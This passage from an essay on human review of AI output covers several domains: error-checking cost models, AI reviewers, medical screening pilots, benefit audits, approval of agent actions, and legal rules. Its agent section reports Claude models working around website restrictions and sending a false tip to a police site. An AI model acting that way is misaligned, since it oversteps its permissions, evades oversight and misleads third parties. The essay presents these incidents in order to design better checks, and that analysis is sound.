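Ahuja then worked out how much output a person would have to review to leave no more than 1% of items wrong. Ahuja set the threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half, much as an office would set it in a pilot and apply it to new work.

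| Instructions | Accuracy | Share needing review | Kept within the 1% limit | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 |
| With citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 |
| With self-checking as well | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 |

Halving the review is worth two extra seconds of computing, but the fall from 100% to 49% partly reflects how Ahuja counted. The plain set-ups produced no confidence figures, so Ahuja counted all of their output as needing review. A company that used other flags, such as sums that don't add up, might have needed less. The confidence figures were also weak, scoring 0.63 on average, below Ahuja's own standard, and 0.52 on summaries of real filings. Some of the reduction probably came from easy work. Every set-up copied the fund terms perfectly, so a reviewer could safely skip checking those terms even if the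 confidence figures meant little.

Self-checking didn't reliably help. It appears to cut the share of output reviewed a little further, to 44%, but Ahuja calculated with hindsight that keeping errors within the limit required reviewing at least 47%. Some of the reduction therefore came from skipping output that needed review. (The difference between 16 and 17 set-ups is too small to mean much.) Compared with the plain instructions, the full set made accuracy worse in 11 cases and better in four, which could be chance. Self-checking did raise the share of citations that appeared in the source, from 93% to 95%. That may justify nearly double the computing time where an auditor will trace every figure, but Ahuja's results give little reason to count self-checking as a review.

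The real savings may be smaller, because most of the test documents were synthetic and cleaner than what a firm receives. Ahuja also found a mistake in one answer key, which caused two models' correct answers to be marked wrong and a third model to look perfect because it had made the same mistake. An office that sets its threshold by comparing AI output with its own old records runs the same risk.

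### How long to check

Deming's rule treats a check as something with a fixed price, whereas a person reading a draft can spend one minute or 20. Lijo models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V ÷ κ)

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86%, and 15 minutes finds 95%. Each extra minute finds less than the one before, so at some point the next minute costs more than it saves. Lijo shows that this happens when the chance that the draft still hides an error has fallen to

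break-even error rate = κ ÷ (c − R)

where c is the number of minutes lost if an error escapes and R is the number needed to repair one that the checker finds. If an escaped error costs ten hours and a repair takes ten minutes, the break-even rate is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. When the AI's error rate is already lower than that, nobody should check its drafts. When it is higher, the best checking time is

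κ × ln(AI's error rate ÷ break-even error rate)

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

In this model, a better AI saves time but doesn't reduce escaped errors, because the reviewer responds by checking less. This holds until the AI is good enough to need no checking. A falling catch rate can therefore be the right response to a better AI, even though it looks like carelessness. The reviewer in the third row misses 42% of errors but lets through no more than the reviewer in the first row, who works four times as long.

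The number of escaped errors does fall if errors become quicker to find. Halving κ, perhaps by linking each figure to its source, would halve both the break-even rate, to 0.42%, and the number of escaped errors. In experiments described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants also engaged more with checking when it took less effort, or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them.

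Lijo also calculates how much time a reviewer loses by trusting an AI too much. A reviewer who believes that an AI makes a tenth of the errors it really makes saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra errors that escape turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. One who believes the AI makes ten times as many errors as it does loses only about seven minutes. Someone who isn't sure how good an AI is should therefore assume it is worse than it seems. By the rule of three, the office in this example would need about 352 drafts in a row without an error to justify not checking at all.

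These results depend on assumptions that often fail. One is that the reviewer considers all the harm from an error that gets through, though most of it usually falls on other people. A reviewer who would personally lose only one of the ten hours has a break-even rate of 10%, and so has no selfish reason to check an AI that gets 9% of its drafts wrong.

The model also assumes that anyone who looks long enough will find the error. That is more realistic for a wrong digit than for a figure that breaks a rule the reviewer has forgotten. Suppose reviewers can't recognise 30% of an AI's errors however long they look. Those errors would escape in 3% of drafts from an AI with a 10% error rate, on top of the 0.85%, but in only 0.6% of drafts from one with a 2% error rate, so a better AI would reduce escaped errors after all. I expect such errors to be common in professional work, where errors tend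 to be matters of judgment, so the flat column in the table is best read as a warning about easily checked work.

Lijo also assumes at most one error per draft, no false alarms, and a reviewer who decides in advance how long to look. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error found, an error escapes in 0.60% of drafts from an AI that is wrong 30% of the time and in 0.84% of drafts from one that is wrong 2% of the time, so the better AI does slightly worse. With other assumptions about how quickly people find errors, the escape rate changes as the AI improves. But however quickly people find errors, a reviewer who overestimates the AI's accuracy will check no longer than a well-informed one and let through at least as many errors.

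### When reviewers run out of time

A cost formula can call for more checking than people have time to do. Naito writes the limit as

number of outputs to review × time per output ≤ reviewers' available time

If the 2,000 flagged invoices take three minutes each, the company needs 100 hours to check them. With only 50, it must skip some invoices or rush them all. Lijo's model uses a rule from naval search theory: the searcher should ignore the least likely places and spend enough time on each of the others to make the chance of a miss the same in all of them. If errors would cost about the same on every invoice, the reviewer would skip the least suspicious invoices and spend the most time on the most suspicious.

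It also helps to check early. Deming estimates that correcting an office error after it has passed through several stages can cost 20, 50 or 100 times as much as correcting it at the start. Zhu and colleagues have a person confirm how the AI has matched the columns in a data file before any program converts the data, because a wrong match is much easier to fix at that point. For the same reason, it helps to check an agent's plan and first few steps before later work builds on a mistake.

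### AI checking AI

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers. The drafts were short briefs with nine figures taken from three companies' financial filings, and some contained one planted error. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one figure at a time. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as three minutes and each error that got through as ten hours. Checking all nine figures thus counted as 27 minutes, and by Deming's rule it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes ÷ 600 minutes).

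In 96% of reviews, the reviewer looked up either nothing or everything, which is much closer to Deming's factory than to the careful searcher in Lijo's formula. It checked nothing three times out of four when told that 2% of drafts were wrong, and it always checked every figure when told that 10% or more were wrong. A single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, so a partial check would sometimes have been better, though only by a few minutes per draft.

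Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% but told it that the rate was 3%. It made no lookups on 29 of them, and nine of the 40 finished briefs (22.5%) contained a wrong figure. None did when the reviewer knew the true rate. Using the time values in the instructions, understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of losses from escaped errors. The reviewer was no worse at recognising errors, since it corrected every one that its lookups exposed.

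Telling the reviewer that claims about the drafter's record were unverified barely helped. The reviewer often repeated that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing, and seven of the 40 briefs went out wrong. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored the reviewer's performance, while warning about it did not. An office that uses AI reviewers should probably keep a vendor's accuracy claims out of the reviewers' instructions and supply an error rate it has measured itself.

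Leaving the rate out altogether can also lead to unnecessary checking. In another part of the test, the reviewer knew nothing about the drafter and checked every line of 20 drafts, none of which contained an error. Although a cheaper model wrote the drafts, drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long. All of these results come from one reviewer model that was told the costs explicitly, and most of the errors were planted. Lijo says the results are not direct evidence about people.

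Naito objects to AI reviewers on principle, because a checker that is itself sometimes wrong needs checking, and a person who relies on it to approve work is certifying something nobody has reviewed. This is a strong objection to letting an AI reviewer give final approval, but a weaker one to using it to choose what people check. Suppose an AI reviewer costs two cents an invoice and flags 40% of the wrong invoices and 5% of the correct ones. For the 10,000 invoices, it costs $200 and flags 570, of which 80 are wrong. A person checks those 570 for $570 and catches 56 errors, which saves $2,240. Even a mediocre AI reviewer can therefore save more than it costs, although the flags in the earlier example did better.

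The office still has to measure the 40%. Rechecking invoices that the AI reviewer passed is a better test than planting errors, because a model may easily catch errors a person invented but miss the kind it would make itself.

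## Review in medicine, public benefits and software

Selective review has been tested in at least one large randomised trial. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system decided which mammograms needed only one reader. The trial screened 105,934 women from April 2021 to December 2022, and the researchers followed them for about two years to find out which cancers the screening had missed.

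### Breast screening with one reader or two

The AI, a commercial product called Transpara, scores each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas, but only after the radiologist had looked at the images without the marks. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. In 0.8% of cases the software failed to produce a score, and two radiologists read the examination, as is standard.

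The researchers could have stopped the trial after 80,000 women if the AI-supported group had only three detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the five expected with two readers. The AI-supported group had 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women.

| AI score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
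| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The score is an unusually informative guide to which examinations need a second reader. If a second reader for scores 1 to 7 had found 50% more cancers, that would have been three more cancers for 30,464 more readings. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, each extra cancer would have taken about 200 hours of a radiologist's time.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the numbers of cancers and readings for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the main result, on interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers between two screenings or within two years of the last one.

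| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for less reading work. They observed 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI-supported reading may therefore miss slightly more cancers than two radiologists do, but probably not 20% more. It took 44% fewer readings.

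The higher detection rate is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the women in that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within the two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ (they had not spread into surrounding tissue), and about half of that increase was in high-grade cancers, which worry doctors more.

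The rate of false alarms was 1.5% in both groups, which Lång and colleagues took as a sign that the AI hadn't led radiologists astray. But this rate can only show whether radiologists believed wrong warnings. A radiologist who relaxes after seeing a low score may miss a cancer, and nobody will know until it becomes an interval cancer. The final results are much better evidence on this point, and they are reassuring. Lång and colleagues had wanted the scores to influence radiologists, by making them more suspicious of high-risk images and less prone to false alarms on the rest. They warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much once they believe it is safe.

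The radiologists did all the reading at one centre, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience. The trial also can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks on the images, because the radiologists got both.

### Eye screening with no reader

In MASAI, a radiologist read every examination, including the 30,464 low-scoring ones, in which the single reader found only six cancers. IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, works without a human reader. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software gives one of two results: a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to test again in 12 months. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR in 2018.

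The evidence came from a trial with 900 participants at ten primary-care sites, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They set targets in advance for the system to detect 85% of patients who had more than mild disease and clear 82.5% of those who didn't. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. If 200 in every 1,000 patients have more than mild disease, the software will miss about 26 of them and refer about 74 others unnecessarily. The 95% confidence interval for detection ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be somewhat below the target.

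An accuracy bar of 85% makes sense even for a disease that causes blindness when many patients never see a specialist. Even a flawless specialist would detect fewer cases than the software if fewer than 87% of patients turned up. Patients whom the software refers must still turn up for treatment, so a clinic gains only if a positive result persuades more of them to go. The disease usually progresses slowly, so a repeat test the following year can catch some of the cases the software missed, as a second reader would, but only if those patients come back.

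### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an approach that reduces review as the AI builds up a record. In January 2026 the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The patient proves their identity, photographs the medicine's label and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The system then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are permitted, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

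The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, once a month |

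Other accounts differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in phase two. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians must review 250 decisions in each class of drug, rather than 250 patients in all. The second difference matters because 250 patients spread over 191 drugs is little more than one patient per drug.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, or about 6% of all requests, the physician wanted more information first. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and Doctronic counted a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it, which produced its published figure of 97%. This method favors the AI because only the disputed renewals get a second review. The test would be fairer if a second physician also reviewed some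 of the approved renewals.

Physicians also thought the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew and passed on for clinical reasons. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. This would change its error rate, so the cases reviewed before the change would be weaker evidence of its accuracy afterwards.

About three months in, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found ways someone might abuse the system. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, notes that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. But Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews behind these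 figures. The state has since started an independent evaluation and had one drug removed from the list.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement too late, and called on the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision. This is a good reason to continue phase one, but it does not justify the later phases, which the pilot had not reached after seven months.

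The early results cannot rule out dangerous errors in the later phases. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 1,250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400, by the rule of three. Suppose the system then handles 10,000 renewals a month and gets one in 1,000 dangerously wrong. A 5% sample would miss all ten errors in about 60% of months. Even when the sample included an error, a patient with a 30-day supply might have finished the tablets before anyone reviewed the renewal.

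Pharmacists could catch some of these errors sooner. They see every renewal, labeled as coming from an AI, before the patient gets the medicine, and they can send it to a physician. Doctronic will not start measuring how often they do this until phase two.

Utah has since applied a similar schedule to first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app that prescribes acne treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, checks those for the next 500 daily after they are issued, and then reviews a sample every week. Choosing a treatment is harder than renewing one, but these are creams and gels for adults without severe acne, and the software can only pick from treatments approved in advance. A physician who reviews a prescription the next day can also still act on a mistake.

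### When the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check clinicians' work. While the clinician fills in the patient's record, the software compares it with good practice and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to look at a red warning but decides what to do about it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the software over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics.

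Physicians who rated a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors by clinicians who had the AI. Patients in the two groups reported about equally good recoveries, so the study doesn't show that fewer errors made people healthier. OpenAI, whose model the software used, ran the study with Penda.

Those reductions may still be worth having, even though 16% would be a dismal catch rate for a human checker, because the clinician would otherwise have worked alone. When the software misses an error, the patient is no worse off than before, unless the clinician has become less careful because they expect a warning. A false alarm takes up a few moments of the clinician's time. An AI that only adds warnings can therefore be held to a much lower standard of accuracy than one that replaces a reader, as in Sweden, or one that acts by itself, as in Utah's later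 phases.

Clinicians took more notice of the warnings after Penda had colleagues coach them in using the software. Without that coaching, the same model might have achieved very little.

### Food benefits

SNAP, the main US food-benefit programme, has a properly measured error rate, which most offices lack. Each month state auditors draw a random sample of households, re-examine their files and interview the recipients again. The USDA (2026), the federal agriculture department, puts the national error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in over- and underpayments. The rate is a share of the money, so a large mistake raises it more than a small one. States with rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5% to 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases from as early as October 2027.

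An audit measures errors after the money has gone out. To prevent errors, a state can have experienced staff check cases before payment, but it can't afford to check them all. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, from November 2026, simulates different ways to choose what staff check. A risk score ranks households by how likely their case is to contain an error, and staff then search the case to find it. An AI flag would point to a specific discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a payslip. With combined review, staff check the flagged items first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases that have no flags.

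| How staff choose | Assumed time | Assumed chance of correcting an error that is there | Places brought below 6%, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores alone | 10 minutes per part of a case | 50% | 25 |
| AI flags alone | 5 minutes per flag | 80% | 19 |
| Combined | As above | As above | 26 |

Where both methods reached the target, review by risk score alone typically took about seven times as long as combined review. Much of combined review's advantage comes from the assumptions. Four in five flags are assumed to be right, and a five-minute check of a flag corrects an error 64% of the time, or about once every eight minutes. An ordinary search succeeds half the time when the part searched contains an error, which means 20 minutes per success, and the average is longer because most parts contain no error.

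The simulation may also overstate how long those ordinary searches take. It draws on the experience of one state whose staff checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes a case, but it allows 20 minutes for that job. When searches took half as long as assumed, the typical cost ratio fell from seven to 3.5. It fell to 2.8 when they succeeded 80% of the time. Combined review was still cheaper in most places, but the saving is likely to be less than sevenfold.

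Flags alone fall short because some errors, such as a job the applicant never mentions, don't appear in the documents. If 80% of visible errors were flagged and staff corrected 80% of those, they would fix at most 64% of the visible errors. Cutting the national rate from 10.62% to 6% requires removing about 44% of the errors by value, so flags alone would be enough only if at least 68% of the errors were visible in the files. In the simulation, California quickly gets below 6% with flags alone, while Massachusetts runs out of visible errors before reaching 6%.

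Careless checking of flags is at least as harmful as weak flagging. If staff correct only 60% of the real errors they are shown, combined review gets 24 of the 27 places below the target, compared with 25 when the AI flags only 60% of visible errors, because nobody searches a flagged case again. Letting staff search the unflagged parts of flagged cases brings all 27 places below 6%, but usually costs more.

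Nobody has yet shown that an AI can flag 80% of the visible errors in real case files. The simulation also starts from error rates generally a few points below the official ones, which makes the target easier to reach. It leaves out the families who would wait longer for food money while somebody resolved a false flag.

### Software that changes faster

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague can review before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later undid did not rise.

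This is good news, but the same error rate on twice the volume means twice as many errors, as Naito argues about applications to an agency. Customers who suffer from each faulty change are worse off unless the extra features make up for the additional errors.

Counting reverts also misses some errors, because a change is reverted only when someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. If a developer repairs the fault with another pull request, the repair counts as more output and the original mistake isn't counted. Undiscovered security holes aren't counted either. Developers told to double their output may also split their work into smaller changes, each less likely to need reverting.

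The revert rate therefore can't show whether reviewers kept up. If they had started catching a smaller share of errors, the additional errors they missed might turn up months later as bug reports. The company could find out sooner by having experienced developers recheck a random sample of approved changes, or by planting faults to see whether reviewers catch them.

### Approving what an agent does

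A reviewer can check a pull request before it is merged, but an agent that browses websites or runs commands acts immediately unless something stops it. Its owner therefore has to decide which actions need approval beforehand.

Suppose a task takes 200 steps, and only five of them can't be undone. A person who approves every step at 20 seconds each spends 67 minutes, nearly always on something harmless like opening a file, and attention fades when errors are that rare. If the person instead spends three minutes on each of the five steps that can't be undone, the review takes 15 minutes. This is probably also safer, because three minutes is long enough to look at the evidence.

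But it depends on someone correctly listing the acts that can't be undone. Deleting records, paying money and sending email are obvious examples, but a web search can also disclose a client's name to an outside company. Whether an act can be undone also depends on the system the agent is working in. A deletion is reversible only if the agent can't reach the backup. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and the data needed to restore it.

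An approver can also miss an error the agent made earlier in the task. A payment request may look normal even though the agent took the account number from the wrong file 50 steps before, so the request should show where the number came from.

Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

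In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did little harm, but the incident took two months to be detected and reported, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*, October 2026).

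People reviewing the agent's records afterwards could find out what it had sent, but it was too late to take it back. If a detective had acted on the tip, two months would have been plenty of time to question an innocent person. Agents routinely fill in web forms, and a list of dangerous acts limited to payments and deletions would not have covered this one. It is safer to require approval before an agent sends any information to an outsider, except on sites the owner has cleared.

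Something other than the agent also has to enforce the rule, given how often the models worked around restrictions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from a gate that stops the action from running. Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes the risk, but it also prevents Anthropic from learning anything that requires testing on the live web. That is a reasonable trade for a test, but many agents would be useless at work without internet access.

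An agent that has behaved well might be given more freedom, much as Utah's renewal system is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends extending that freedom one kind of action at a time, not treating success at one kind as evidence about another, and always requiring approval for some actions. Filing 1,000 documents correctly is very little evidence that an agent should send email. Similarly, 250 renewals of blood-pressure tablets would be little evidence about how the system handles antidepressants, which is a good argument for the count by drug class that Medical Economics describes.

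### Why some reviews worked better

The arrangements differ most in how anybody finds out about an error that the review missed.

| Arrangement | When a person decides | What reveals a missed error |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Before every result | Later diagnoses, over about two years |
| Eye screening | Only after a referral | The next screening, if the patient comes |
| Utah renewals, phase one | Before every renewal | Reviews by the company's physicians, with an independent evaluation under way |
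| Penda Health | During the visit, with warnings | Ratings of a sample by other physicians |
| Food benefits (simulated) | Before payment, in chosen cases | State auditors' random sample |
| Software company | Usually before the change goes in | Developers who notice and revert |
| Anthropic's police tip | After the act | An investigation two months later |

MASAI's result is the most trustworthy because a cancer becomes apparent whether or not the radiologist was paying attention. Food-benefit audits are nearly as trustworthy, since the auditors go back to the household for information the original staff never had. In Utah and at the software company, the evidence so far comes mostly from people inside the organisation, who may miss the same errors as the first reviewer or have reasons to find few errors. Those reviews may work, but a low error count there is much weaker evidence that they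 do.

People also contributed most when they had information the AI lacked, an advantage reviewers lose if they see only the AI's summary. Of the 440 women whom a single radiologist called back in the Swedish safety analysis, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump, which the images alone might not have explained. Similarly, the food-benefit simulation needs ordinary searches because a caseworker can ask about a job that appears in no document.

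How soon output needs checking also depends on how quickly an error can cause harm. Eye screening can leave a missed case for a year because the disease usually progresses slowly, but a false police tip must be stopped before the agent sends it. Utah's schedule looks weakest here. It moves from checking prescriptions before patients get the medicine to checking a small sample every month, and the timing of that change depends on the number of patients, not on how quickly a particular drug can do damage. The same physician time would be better used by checking riskier drugs before issue for longer and moving safer ones to sampling sooner.

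## Legal duties to review, and who answers for errors

If an insurer's AI refuses 100,000 treatments a year and is right 99.9% of the time, it still wrongly refuses 100 people. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) argues that accuracy alone can't justify handing a decision to a machine, because someone has to explain a wrong decision, accept responsibility for it, offer a way to correct it and make amends for any harm. On this view, even a correct decision can be unjust if the person affected had no way to challenge it.

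Ahn's argument justifies less checking than it first seems to. Explanations and appeals come after a decision, and only for people who ask. A company can also pay compensation for an output that none of its staff read. Someone could therefore agree with Ahn and still let an AI send most decisions unchecked, as long as a named official had the information to explain them and the power to reverse them. The case for checking beforehand is strongest where an appeal would come too late, as for a patient who gets much sicker while waiting for treatment.

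### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and medical devices. *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight (European Commission online text), requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article doesn't generally require them to review each output, or to catch any particular share of the errors.

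The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

A separate rule, the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires the provider to declare the figure in the instructions. The EU AI Act sets no minimum figure, so a customer who reads that a system is 94% accurate still has to decide whether that is enough for the job.

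Laws rarely mention automation bias, and the Act's reference to it may not achieve much. The Greek teachers who thought less of the AI than of a colleague still deferred more to its harsh marks, so knowing that a machine may be wrong is evidently not enough to prevent the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, points out that the Act divides responsibility for countering the bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the reviewer's employer decides how many cases the reviewer must check in a day.

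These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

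Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Because this is a right of appeal, no one has to review the decision before it takes effect.

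A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after a negative report from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA outlined its methods but kept the details secret. It also said that the lenders made the decisions.

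The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In Germany, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't owe applicants an explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement made no difference when people nearly always followed the score.

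How often people follow recommendations is a poor test of whether they think about them. If the recommendations are right 98% of the time, a careful loan officer will follow about 98% of them and one who never opens the file will follow 100%, so their rates will look much the same. A lender could quickly tell the two officers apart by planting some wrong recommendations among the real ones.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it, but an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the idea, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states had agreed on their position and would begin negotiating the final law.

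California has a stricter rule for a narrower set of decisions. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars a health insurer's AI from denying, delaying or changing care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional can do that, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation. The ban doesn't cover approvals, which makes sense because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money and is less likely to harm the patient's health than a wrong denial.

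| Rule | Accuracy bar | Duty to review |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | None | People must be able to oversee the system; two must confirm a biometric match |
| AI Act, Article 15 | "Appropriate", with a figure the provider declares | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No figure, but a duty to minimise the risk of errors | After the decision, if the person affected asks |
| California's Act | No figure, but insurers must review the tool's performance periodically | Before every denial |

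None of the four specifies how long a reviewer should take. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the report. California's Act would presumably rule out a 1.2-second review, since nobody can consider a medical history that fast. But a doctor who spent two minutes on each file might comply and still miss most of the errors.

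### Invented citations in court

Courts hold lawyers responsible for everything they file, whether or not an AI wrote it. Language models sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and quotations, so this rule has become a large natural test of a duty to check.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of rulings in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The list had 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,812 by late July 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough to Ensure Success*. On 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). The list therefore grew by about five cases a day between late July and 10 October.

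These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI, and the list can't include fabrications that nobody noticed. Specialised tools also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found rates of 17% to 33% in leading AI tools for legal research, though the tools may have improved since.

Courts have penalized lawyers for failing to check AI output, not for using AI. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which ChatGPT made up police testimony. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. UNC Law Library notes that one US state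 has also amended its court rules so that filings must include verification that the cited authorities exist and are cited accurately.

A lawyer can also check a brief for the wrong thing. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Leiske v. Kidd, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In January the defendants complained that some of the quotations and legal rules in the plaintiffs' brief were made up. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise the brief without checking the citations. The lawyer also filed a new version, which dropped the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

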